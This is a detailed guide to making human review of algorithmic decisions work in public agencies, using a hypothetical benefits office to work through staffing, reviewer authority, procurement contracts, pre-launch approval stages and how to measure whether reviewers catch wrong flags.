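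Green defends experiments with volunteers as a cheap first step. If most volunteers miss an error because of how a screen presents it, the agency has reason to test whether its own staff miss it too.

All these findings also come from systems that return a score, category, match or simple recommendation. None of these studies measured how well officials catch errors in text written by a large language model. A summary of a medical file is harder to check than a risk score, because the reviewer has to notice what the summary leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. In-Mind reports that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI becomes more advanced. The hotline screeners' success may not carry over to caseworkers who check fluent summaries.

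### Whether Green's remedy follows

Green wants agencies to justify, in two stages, using a system for high-stakes decisions before they adopt it. He does not propose removing reviewers and leaving decisions to algorithms.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the system in writing. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, which better accuracy or review could not fix. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests show the algorithm can be trusted. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the decision-making. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows it improves their decisions.

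The benefits office falls into one of those remaining cases. Eligibility depends mostly on fixed rules, so the decision needs little discretion, but a model that is wrong in one flag out of five is not very trustworthy. Under Green's scheme, caseworkers would keep deciding applications without the model until the office could show that they decide better with it.

The agency must also show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system, followed by monitoring after launch. When he wrote, he had found no policy that required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before use.

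The second stage is approval by the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded, as US federal agencies already do for regulations.

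The evidence supports the testing requirement more strongly than it supports the vote. Reviewers performed so differently in Poland and Pennsylvania that an agency can't infer from either how well its own reviewers will perform. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly argued when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

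Public approval addresses the separate question of who should decide whether the state may use such a system at all. A council can reasonably decide whether residents accept face recognition, but it is less able to judge whether reviewers will catch 40% or 90% of wrong flags. Its approval could give a poor system the same false reassurance that Green criticises in human review. He would reply that the council should see the test results before it votes, but that answers the objection only if someone independent has checked them.

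Delaying approval of a tool can also do harm. In Allegheny County, the share of investigations that ended without the family needing services fell from 63% to 56% after the tool arrived. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the tool caused the drop, but if it did, a long approval process would have meant more unnecessary visits to families. Caseworkers without an algorithm also make mistakes that nobody counts. The benefits office should therefore first run the same test on caseworkers deciding alone, to learn how many qualified applicants they refuse. It can then judge whether the model and its reviewers do better.

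## Setting up the reviewer's job

Hotline screeners in Pennsylvania disagreed with a computer far more often than clerks in Polish job centres did, probably in part because of how their agencies had set up the job. An agency sets up the job by writing the job description, deciding the caseload and designing the screen. The law gives it little guidance beyond words such as "authority", "competence" and "support".

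According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK data protection regulator's draft guidance also requires reviewers to look at a decision while they can still change it and to understand the system's logic and limitations. An official could meet all these requirements on paper but have only seven minutes per file and a manager who dislikes overrides.

### Four conditions for effective review

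Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They need "epistemic access", or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and see what would reduce it. They need enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or very bored person can't reliably do. And they need fitting intentions: they must want to reduce the risk, and no other interest can outweigh this.

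The conditions come from philosophical and legal analysis and existing research, not from a test of the framework itself. People can meet each one to varying degrees. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three also make someone morally responsible for the outcome, so an agency that denies its reviewers information or time can't fairly blame them for the refusals they sign.

For the invented benefits office, the job description might include these lines:

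| Condition | What the job description says |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can grant a flagged application without a supervisor's approval, and can pause refusals if they suspect a wider fault |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer sees the applicant's whole file and the documents the model used, and can contact the applicant |
| Self-control | The reviewer handles at most 18 files a day and has no other duties during review hours |
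| Fitting intentions | The reviewer's task is to reach the right decision on each application; managers do not set targets for accepting or rejecting flags |

### Authority to change the outcome

The hotline screeners often disagreed even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But if only disagreement needs a second signature, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree. The best argument for requiring approval is that it guards against mistakes and favouritism, such as a reviewer granting a friend's claim, but the office can guard against both by checking some grants and refusals afterwards.

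Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but change nothing, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Rejecting a flag at the benefits office would be a pseudo-option if it sent the application back to the same model, which then flagged it again.

Managers can also informally take away a reviewer's authority to override the system. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS checklist recommends stating the power to override in the reviewer's task description, which the reviewer can then at least cite if a manager objects.

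The checklist also recommends that reviewers be able to halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. An office may hesitate to let one junior official stop a system that handles 10,000 applications a month. It could limit the power to pausing refusals while the system monitor investigates. Unflagged applications would still go ahead, and a mistaken pause would delay some refusals by a few days.

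Authority may also affect how reviewers see their work. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding is about perceptions, not how many errors people catch, but a reviewer who feels unconnected to a refusal has less reason to read the file.

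### What the reviewer needs to know

A reviewer needs to see the flag, the applicant's file, and which input the model used. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do covers a system's output but never mentions its input. If the model missed a payslip because the applicant had sent a photograph of it, a reviewer with a list of the documents the model used could spot the omission in seconds.

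The EDPS checklist recommends masking sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. It also recommends showing the model's confidence in each output, which is more debatable. Reviewers can use low confidence to decide which outputs to check most carefully, but high confidence may discourage them from checking at all, and the EDPS warns elsewhere that systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities.

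Training should include the model's real mistakes. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias. The office could give each new reviewer 50 old files, ten of them wrongly flagged, and go over the ones they missed with them. It should also tell reviewers which mistake matters most and what evidence is enough to overturn a flag. Poland's clerks had no clear guidelines on when to override.

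Reviewers must also know whether their job is to decide cases or to supervise a system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants started re-marking every answer, realised that they couldn't check them all, and found the work inefficient and frustrating.

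The participants then designed their own screens on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to find borderline cases. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject choice for individual tests, so that users wouldn't slip back into marking.

Removing that choice suits someone who monitors a system's overall results. It would be wrong for the benefits office's reviewers, because their job is to decide each case afresh and record the decision. Sorting could still help them, because a reviewer who sees all the flags for people with irregular earnings together is more likely to notice that the model handles those cases badly. But the workshops were small and did not test whether the new screens helped people catch more errors.

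### Working out the staffing

An agency can do a lot to protect or undermine self-control, Sterz and colleagues' third condition, through the workload it gives reviewers. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

Suppose a careful review at the benefits office takes 20 minutes. In that time, the reviewer reads the documents, compares them with the eligibility rules, phones the applicant if something is unclear and writes down the reasons. The month's 1,000 flags then take 333 hours. A full-time official works about 167 hours a month, but leave, training, meetings and breaks reduce the time for reviews to 120. The office therefore needs 2.8 reviewers, or three in practice.

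| Reviewers | Review hours a month | Minutes per flag, if shared equally | Flags that can get 20 minutes | Wrong flags among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 21.6 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 240 | 14.4 | 720 | 56 |
| 1 | 120 | 7.2 | 360 | 128 |

The last column assumes that one flag in five is wrong throughout.

If a budget cut leaves the office with one reviewer, that person can spend 7.2 minutes on each file. They can instead review 360 files properly and sign the other 640 unread, in which case the office refuses 128 qualified applicants. Or they can hold the 640 files, which creates a backlog that grows by 640 every month.

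The office's paperwork stays the same. The reviewer still has the training, the authority and an override button, and still signs each refusal. The EU AI Act requires "necessary support" for the reviewer but sets no minimum review time. In the UK, a refusal that someone signs without reading would probably count as a solely automated decision, so the budget cut could change the legal status of 640 decisions a month without any change in policy.

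A backlog has one advantage over signing off on unread cases, because managers can see it and have to explain it. But people with no savings can't wait months for a benefit. The office could instead make 20 minutes per review a condition of the system's approval and limit flags to the number its staff can review, which would be 360 a month with one reviewer. Caseworkers would decide the remaining applications without the model, or the office would have to accept that more unqualified applicants get paid.

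The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a real agency should time its own caseworkers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes checking a request for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't answered a lawsuit. That is less than 7.2 minutes, but it doesn't show that 7.2 minutes is enough for a benefits case. Court staff may need more time than they spend to catch a mistake, and a benefits file may hold more to check.

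### Removing the reasons to agree

Reviewers with enough time can still have reasons not to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments, had targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. According to the EDPS, many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

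The office should treat 18 files a day as a cap to protect the reviewer's attention, since a target of 18 would encourage them to hurry. It should also keep acceptance and rejection counts out of performance appraisals. A target for overrides would be no better than one for acceptances, because a reviewer could meet it by overturning correct flags.

Sterz and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which one person has two conflicting jobs. Their example is a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. The benefits office would create a similar conflict if it made a reviewer responsible for the savings the model was supposed to produce. Since the head of the benefits division owns the model, reviewers should be able to take concerns past that person to the director.

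Reviewers who disagree should be protected, but they still need supervision because some may be careless or prejudiced. The office should log every decision and look for patterns. When a wrong refusal gets through, the EDPS checklist recommends asking what went wrong and why, instead of looking for a scapegoat. The reviewer may have been careless, or may have had 60 files to read that day.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

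A reviewer who sees the output first may notice mainly the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues discuss showing the output only after the reviewer has made up their mind, and the EDPS reports that some radiologists already work this way.

The main arguments against hiding the AI's output from reviewers concern time and attention. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes people checking AI-made product advertisements for errors, with or without an AI's findings on the screen. Without the findings, one reviewer's median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 to 1.5 minutes over the last 20, and the share of scenes in which they marked the product as wrong fell from 25% to 12%. With the findings, the same reviewer marked between 50% and 61% throughout. This is one person's record, and it doesn't show whether the findings kept the reviewer alert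 or the reviewer just accepted them. Still, an office that hides the output would be wise to give reviewers short batches.

Reviewers at the benefits office receive only flagged files, so they know the model's answer before they open one. To hide the answer, the office would have to mix in about as many unflagged files, which would double the work to 667 hours a month and require six reviewers.

An easier option is to hide only the model's reasons. The reviewer reads the file, records a provisional decision and then sees why the model flagged it. If the reasons point to something the reviewer overlooked, the reviewer can change the decision, and the record will contain both. This won't remove the flag's influence, but it makes the reviewer look for evidence before reading the model's explanation.

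### One reviewer or two

The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. All of the benefits office's refusals have legal effects, so the office would again need six reviewers.

If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong flags, one reviewer per file would miss 60 of the month's 200. If two reviewers checked each file and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 9%, or 18. The real improvement would be smaller, because a file that misleads one official will often mislead another.

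A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would rely on the other and neither would feel fully responsible. The two should check separately, as the EU's rule for biometric matches requires, and they need a way to settle disagreements.

With three reviewers, the office has about 27 hours left after reviewing each flag once. That is enough for 80 independent second reviews, which it could reserve for applicants who would have no income if refused. A senior caseworker could settle any disagreements.

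### Every case or a sample

Reviewing a random 10% of flags would take 33 hours a month instead of 333. The sample would include about 20 of the 200 wrong flags, and the office would refuse the other 180 wrongly flagged people without review. The EDPS also notes that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect. For refusals of benefits, the time saved doesn't justify the harm.

Sampling makes more sense for the 9,000 applications that the model doesn't flag. A mistake there costs public money, but it doesn't deprive a qualified person of income. Reading 1% of these applications would take 30 hours a month and give reviewers practice at deciding ordinary claims. The office would have to hire a fourth reviewer or choose between this and second reviews of 80 applications.

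### Reasons for overriding, accepting or both

The UK Home Office's IPIC tool recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group, alleges that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept the tool's recommendations with little scrutiny. The group says officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office, as quoted by the ICO, says staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either.

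Both accounts could be accurate, because extra work can discourage rejections without any target.

Asking reviewers to explain their overrides can reveal where the model fails. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may decide not to override it. Asking for reasons only when reviewers accept a flag would encourage overrides instead, and the office would learn less about the model's faults.

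The benefits office should ask for both, with about the same effort for each. This adds little work, because accepting a flag means refusing an applicant, and the office usually owes that person reasons anyway. To discourage stock phrases, the form could have the reviewer name the document and rule that settled the case. An answer such as "March payslip, above the income limit" is short, and someone else can check it.

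### Who hears appeals

The reviewer who signed a refusal should not hear the appeal, and a close colleague may be reluctant to say the reviewer was wrong. Whoever hears the appeal should decide from the file and anything the applicant adds, without treating the flag as evidence.

An appeal inside the agency is usually quicker and cheaper than one before a tribunal, but UK immigration cases show the danger of relying on it alone. The Home Office replaced several rights of appeal to a tribunal with an internal "administrative review". Ten years later, *An inspection of administrative reviews*, by the UK's immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), found that the system was "a long way from working in the way that was intended". The inspection was not about AI, but an agency that checks its own decisions faces the same difficulty whether or not a model recommended them.

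The benefits office could offer a quick internal review by a separate team and let claimants keep the right to go to a tribunal afterwards. It should report each successful appeal to the original reviewer and the system monitor. Otherwise the reviewer may never learn that they missed something.

### Signs of a badly designed job

The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An outsider can find some of the problems without testing the reviewers.

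- **Nobody records reasons.** The agency may only have poor records, but it then can't show that anyone considered the case. Identical wording in dozens of files is almost as bad.
- **Reviewers have quotas.** Official policy may not mention them, so ask to see appraisal forms and any weekly table of files per person.
- **Reviewers can't say what the system does.** They don't need to know the mathematics. They should be able to explain what a flag means, which cases the model often gets wrong, and what they would do if they suspected a wider fault.
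- **Disagreeing takes longer than agreeing.** Ask a reviewer to accept one test case and reject another, and count the steps.
- **The hours don't add up.** Multiply the month's flags by the time a proper review takes, and compare the result with the staff rota. Of everything that meaningful human review requires, time is the easiest to check from outside.

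## What to check at each stage before launch

Even reviewers with enough time and authority can't do much if the supplier keeps the logs or if the stop button freezes every open case. An agency can find such problems while they are easy to fix by checking the system at each stage before launch. In the hypothetical benefits office, the director makes most of the decisions at these checks, but other officials sign off on some steps because the director can't judge every choice of data or screen layout.

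| Stage | Decision | Who signs | Record | Ground for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Does the problem need AI, and could a reviewer check the output? | Director | Two-page proposal | A reviewer would have only the output to go on |
| AI inventory | Which rules apply? | AI officer | Entry with purpose, stage and owner | Nobody will act as owner |
| Purchase | Does the contract provide what oversight needs? | Director, after a lawyer and the test lead check it | Contract and bidders' test results | The supplier refuses testing, logs, notice of updates or suspension |
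| Data and target | What should the model learn, and from which records? | Head of appeals | Sample of old cases decided again | The target repeats past mistakes |
| Screen and stop function | Can staff check, change and stop the output? | Lead reviewer | Notes of a trial and a stop drill | A rejected flag returns, or a stop strands open cases |
| Testing | Is the model good enough to try on applicants? | Director | Test report for a named version | The model misses a standard set beforehand |
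| Pilot | Does it work with real reviewers and applicants? | Director; the pilot manager can halt it | Pilot plan and error log | Errors exceed the limit in the plan |
| Launch | Will the office accept the remaining risk? | Director | Approval with limits and an expiry date | A condition is still open |
| Material change | Does the approval still hold? | Director | Comparison of old and new versions | The supplier can't explain the change |

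### Proposal

The head of the benefits division, who will own the system, describes the problem and what else might solve it. If most delays come from missing payslips, a clearer form may help more than a model. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts before it went into production. Officials had concluded that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. An agency can often make at least a rough comparison like this before it pays anyone.

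The owner must also show that a reviewer would have independent evidence to check the model's flags against. To test this, the owner can take ten old applications, imagine a wrong flag on each, and ask a caseworker which document would prove it wrong. A payslip would be enough for a flag about income, but no document would disprove a forecast that a claimant will commit fraud next year. The director should reject a proposal that relies on such forecasts, or limit the model to work that doesn't decide anyone's case, such as forecasting how many claims will arrive.

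Agencies sometimes acquire AI without a proposal for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot. The supplier had offered the chatbot as an extra, and GSA had not required one. The benefits office should keep such a feature switched off until it has gone through the proposal stage.

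### Entry in the AI inventory

The project belongs in the inventory as soon as the director approves the proposal. US federal agencies must publish their inventories at least once a year, according to the National Law Review, but a list updated only once a year could miss a six-month pilot. The office therefore needs its own current list. Its AI officer (the chief AI officer in a US federal agency) records which rules apply and why.

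OMB's 2025 memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) requires federal agencies to judge at this early point, as far as practicable, whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. A footnote describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, but the definition it cites, in M-25-21, says "a principal basis". An official who read only the footnote might wrongly conclude that a model is not high-impact because a reviewer also contributes to the decision.

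The inventory should also include AI that never went through a tender. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that most AI was acquired in other ways, including purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations and contracts that another government had negotiated. One IT leader said it was hard to learn about cheap tools before departments had bought them. Another city required every employee to request an IT review before buying software. The benefits office could go further and have its IT staff refuse to install or connect any AI tool without an inventory number, which would also cover free tools.

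### Purchase: testing before signing

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce reported the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow purchasing, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and predicting costs. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how common each difficulty is. The study covered how agencies buy AI, not how well their staff oversee it afterwards.

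A contract can rule out later oversight. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a tool to help write local disaster plans. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, but that contract didn't allow it to require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Early contracts for Maven, a military system for identifying potential targets in images, lacked clear requirements, and officials found that they couldn't hold suppliers to account.

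Suppliers' paperwork is no substitute for tests. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that US state and local governments give to AI suppliers. In 21 of them, the supplier reported no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. 22 of the 39 forms received the lowest possible score for disclosure about training data. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. In the benefits office, a model could exceed that accuracy by flagging nobody. It would be right about 92% of applications if the 800 people whom the real model rightly flags are the only ones who don't qualify.

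Another supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer should ask who would do that review, because the work may fall to the buyer's own staff.

Suppliers filled in these forms voluntarily, and many of the forms are public, so some suppliers may tell a serious buyer more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues see the forms as a way to start that conversation.

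OMB requires federal agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate bids. The benefits office could run each bidder's model on the same 500 old applications, on a computer it controls, and withhold the correct outcomes from the bidders. It should set the pass mark before running the test. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for performance statistics but didn't know whether the answers were good.

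One requirement is that the model flag no more people than the office's staff can review. Three reviewers have time for 1,080 flags a month at 20 minutes each, so a model that would flag 1,500 people a month fails unless the office hires more reviewers.

### Contract terms that oversight depends on

| Term | What the benefits office would ask for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The office can export every input, flag, model version and reviewer decision, even after the contract ends | An applicant appeals, and the office can't reconstruct the refusal |
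| Error rates | The supplier reports errors each quarter, separately for groups that the office names | An average hides errors among people with irregular earnings |
| Testing | The office can test any version with data that the supplier can't see | The supplier tunes the model to the test |
| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, waits for approval and keeps the old version available | Reviewers check a model whose mistakes they haven't learned to recognise |
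| Suspension | The office can switch off the flags at any time without penalty | Stopping a faulty model also shuts down the case files |
| Support | The supplier fixes faults by a deadline, trains reviewers and helps with appeals and audits | Nobody can explain a flag |
| Data use | The supplier can't use applicants' files to train other products | Private information may end up in someone else's model |

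Some of these terms are compulsory for US federal agencies and others are optional, but the optional ones matter just as much to reviewers. OMB requires contracts to let an agency evaluate a system regularly, and suppliers must provide the access and time for this. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. OMB only encourages agencies to require suppliers to return to the old version if a new one doesn't meet performance standards, and it asks them to consider requiring notice of new features.

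M-25-22 applies to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025. It also applies when an agency extends an older contract, which gives the agency a chance to add missing terms.

A newer GSA clause for products built on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. As Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance. The government may run its own automated assessments and suspend use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and requires suppliers to report a material violation of it within 72 hours.

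The clause wouldn't cover the benefits office's model unless that model used a language model. It also doesn't let the agency veto an update. An office that relies on the clause should still ask for advance notice, because if notice came a week after a bad update, the model might already have produced about 230 flags.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to turn a principle such as "human oversight" into contract language. A buyer can make oversight a mandatory requirement, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition of acceptance. The paper's sample clause for a case-handling system requires that a person be able to override every AI recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision. The benefits office could make the override mandatory, score bidders on how clearly their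 systems show the evidence behind a flag, and withhold final payment until reviewers have used both features in a trial.

The study groups the requirements under five headings: explanations, human control, users' skill and workload, traceability, and changes in the system's behaviour. It also warns that controls the contract doesn't specify may be "technically present but practically unusable". That is plausible, but the study synthesises earlier literature and sampled no tenders. It offers useful wording, but no evidence that agencies using that wording get better oversight.

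### When the supplier refuses

Suppliers often refuse such terms. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers wouldn't provide accuracy figures by demographic group, and one city discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. In a city whose policy required AI reviews, an IT director turned down a supplier that called basic performance information "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though suppliers hadn't met the city's standards.

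The benefits office should therefore decide before negotiations which terms it won't give up. The strongest candidates are testing, logs, notice of updates and the right to suspend, because extra work later can't make up for the lack of any of them. Cities rarely renegotiated their contracts, and after a system had caused harm, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

The main objection is delay. VA leaders told GAO that ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award, and that by then the technology agencies are buying is no longer innovative. A small trial contract can help. Maven's officials later gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. The benefits office could do the same, as long as the contract includes testing rights and doesn't renew automatically.

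### Data and target: a defect caught early

The supplier will train the model on the office's records and proposes training it to predict past refusals. Before the office hands over the files, the head of appeals has two appeals caseworkers decide 300 old refusals again. At 20 minutes a case, this takes 100 hours. They find that 30 of the applicants qualified. The office had refused 24 of those 30 because it mistook one good month of irregular earnings for a regular income.

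The head of appeals refuses to sign until staff have corrected the records of people with irregular earnings. The corrected model wrongly flags 200 people a month, so the office still needs its reviewers.

If nobody had checked, a model trained on the uncorrected refusals might wrongly flag another 100 people a month, for a total of 1,100 flags, 300 of them wrong. Reviewers would probably miss the extra 100, because they learned the same misreading of the rules from the same colleagues. If successful appeals exposed the pattern after six months, the office would have wrongly refused 600 people by then.

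To find the wrong refusals, the office would have to reopen at least 5,400 refusals (800 correct and 100 wrong each month), even if reviewers had caught all the model's other mistakes. This would take one reviewer 1,800 hours, or 15 months. The office would also owe back payments and have to correct the records and retrain the model.

An agency that buys a finished model can't choose what the model was trained to predict, so before signing a contract it has to ask what that was and whose records were used. FEMA officials expected a model that assessed disaster damage from aerial images to have accuracy problems in regions that its training images didn't cover.

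### Screen and stop function

The lead reviewer and a few colleagues try the screen while the supplier can still change it. They look for the document a flag is based on, reject the flag, and check that it stays rejected.

Staff need to test the stop function in a drill. The system monitor stops the model during a working day, and staff check that no refusals go out, open files reach a caseworker and the rest of the software still works.

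The office also needs to know who would decide the 10,000 applications a month if the model were stopped. At 20 minutes each, they would take 3,333 hours, the work of about 28 officials, and the office has three reviewers. It could borrow staff from other teams, or pay urgent claims provisionally and check them later. Without such a plan, managers will hesitate to stop a faulty model even if the stop button works.

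### Testing and pilot

The test lead compares the results with standards that the office set in advance. If the office sets the standards after seeing the results, it will be tempted to lower them to whatever the model achieved. Officials at the US standards agency, NIST, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet, so the office needs to build tests from its own cases.

The report should list the model's known weaknesses. FEMA officials noticed that their damage model was poor at telling different types of dwelling apart. They told the supplier but didn't document the weakness, so colleagues using the same contract might never have found out about it.

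If the model passes, the director can approve the pilot on a tenth of applications, with an end date and a limit on errors. Since the office expects about 20 wrong flags a month, the plan could require the pilot manager to halt the pilot if a second check finds more than 30 in a month, which would rarely happen by chance. The manager shouldn't need anyone's permission to halt it.

Staff should also leave a record when they stop a project. VA staff documented no lessons from the suicide-prevention tool they retired, although the department had several other AI acquisitions with the same purpose. GAO found that none of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. It recommended that each agency change this, and all four agreed. The benefits office would need only a page on what it tried and why it stopped.

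### Launch approval

The director's approval should state the model version, its purpose and the conditions under which it may run. For the benefits office, the conditions would be three trained reviewers in post and no more than 1,080 flags a month.

The director shouldn't launch the system on a promise to meet a condition later, because staff have less reason to finish the work once the system is running. The approval also needs an expiry date. OMB advises federal agencies to set criteria for retiring an AI system where practicable. Those criteria are easiest to agree on before anyone depends on the system.

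A US federal agency also needs an "authorization to operate" before it deploys an AI system as an information system. The authorization mainly covers information security. A system can be secure even if no reviewer has time to read the files, so the authorization can't replace the director's approval.

### Re-approval after a material change

A change is material if it could alter who gets flagged or how well reviewers can check the flags. Examples are a new model version, a different threshold, another data source and an extension to a second benefit. When a change is material, the office returns to the earliest stage it affects. For example, a redesigned screen needs another trial, and extending the system to a second benefit needs a new proposal.

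For a new version, the test lead runs the old and new models on the same applications and looks at whose results changed. Totals can be misleading because both versions might flag 1,000 people, but 150 of those flagged by the new version might not have been flagged by the old one. If the supplier can't explain the change, the office should keep the old version or suspend the flags until it has tested the new one.

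Suppliers sometimes add AI features that cities don't want. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that some suppliers wouldn't let them opt out, and that such features were hard to disable in software the city relied on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

### A shorter procedure for low-risk tools

Approving a spellchecker doesn't require nine stages. OMB excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, from its purchasing rules. To decide whether a product qualifies, agencies consider whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses that don't involve AI. But this test doesn't cover how the product is used, and an official could still paste an applicant's medical history into an exempt one.

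A tool's price is a poor guide to its risk. Many cities let employees buy cheap tools without a review. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

It is safer to base the checks on what the tool will do. If it uses no real people's data, can't affect how the agency treats anyone and can't connect to outside systems, the benefits office needs only a one-hour check. The owner records the tool's purpose, what staff may enter and what the supplier does with that information, then tries the tool on ten examples. The AI officer signs the form and adds the tool to the inventory.

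A tool that rewrites published guidance in plainer language for staff training would qualify. If a caseworker later wants to use it to summarise applicants' letters, the office should start again at the proposal stage, even though the software is the same.

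## Measuring whether the review works

The director of the benefits office approved the model on the understanding that reviewers would catch many of its wrong flags. After launch, the office can easily count how many flags the reviewers reverse, but not how many wrong flags they catch, because nobody knows which 200 of the month's 1,000 flags are wrong. To find out, the office has to test its reviewers and recheck some of their decisions.

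### Why the override rate misleads

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit, tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The log is useful, but an override rate calculated from it doesn't distinguish good reversals from bad ones.

Let W be the number of wrong flags and R the number of right ones. Reviewers catch a share d of the wrong flags (the detection rate) and wrongly reverse a share f of the right ones. Then:

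errors after review = W(1 − d) + R·f

At the benefits office, W is 200 and R is 800. Suppose d is 30% and f is 5%. The reviewers miss 140 wrong flags and reverse 40 right ones, which leaves 180 errors. They reverse 100 flags in all, an override rate of 10%. A reviewer who reversed 10% of flags at random would have the same override rate but leave 260 errors, compared with 200 if nobody reviewed the flags.

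| | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people paid | Total errors | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Review with d = 30%, f = 5% | 140 | 40 | 180 | 10% |
| Random reversal of 10% | 180 | 80 | 260 | 10% |

Review reduces the total only if W·d is greater than R·f. In this office, that means reviewers must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong flag as a right one. If the model improved until only 50 flags in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

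The total counts both kinds of error equally, but they aren't equally bad for someone with no savings. The office should therefore report refusals and payments separately.

A very low override rate is more informative than a high one, because reviewers can't have caught more wrong flags than they reversed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output. A high rate proves little, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also reading a selection of cases.

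### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct way to measure d is to put flags known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch. Planting flags known to be correct measures f in the same way. The office needs both measurements, because a reviewer who reversed every flag would catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true statements that look surprising. Here, one could be a correct flag on an applicant whose payslips look low but who also has rental income.

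The same paper models checking as signal detection, a method from psychology that treats people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their willingness to act. It measures ability as z(d) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The result is about 1.1 for the benefits office's reviewers and zero for random reversal.

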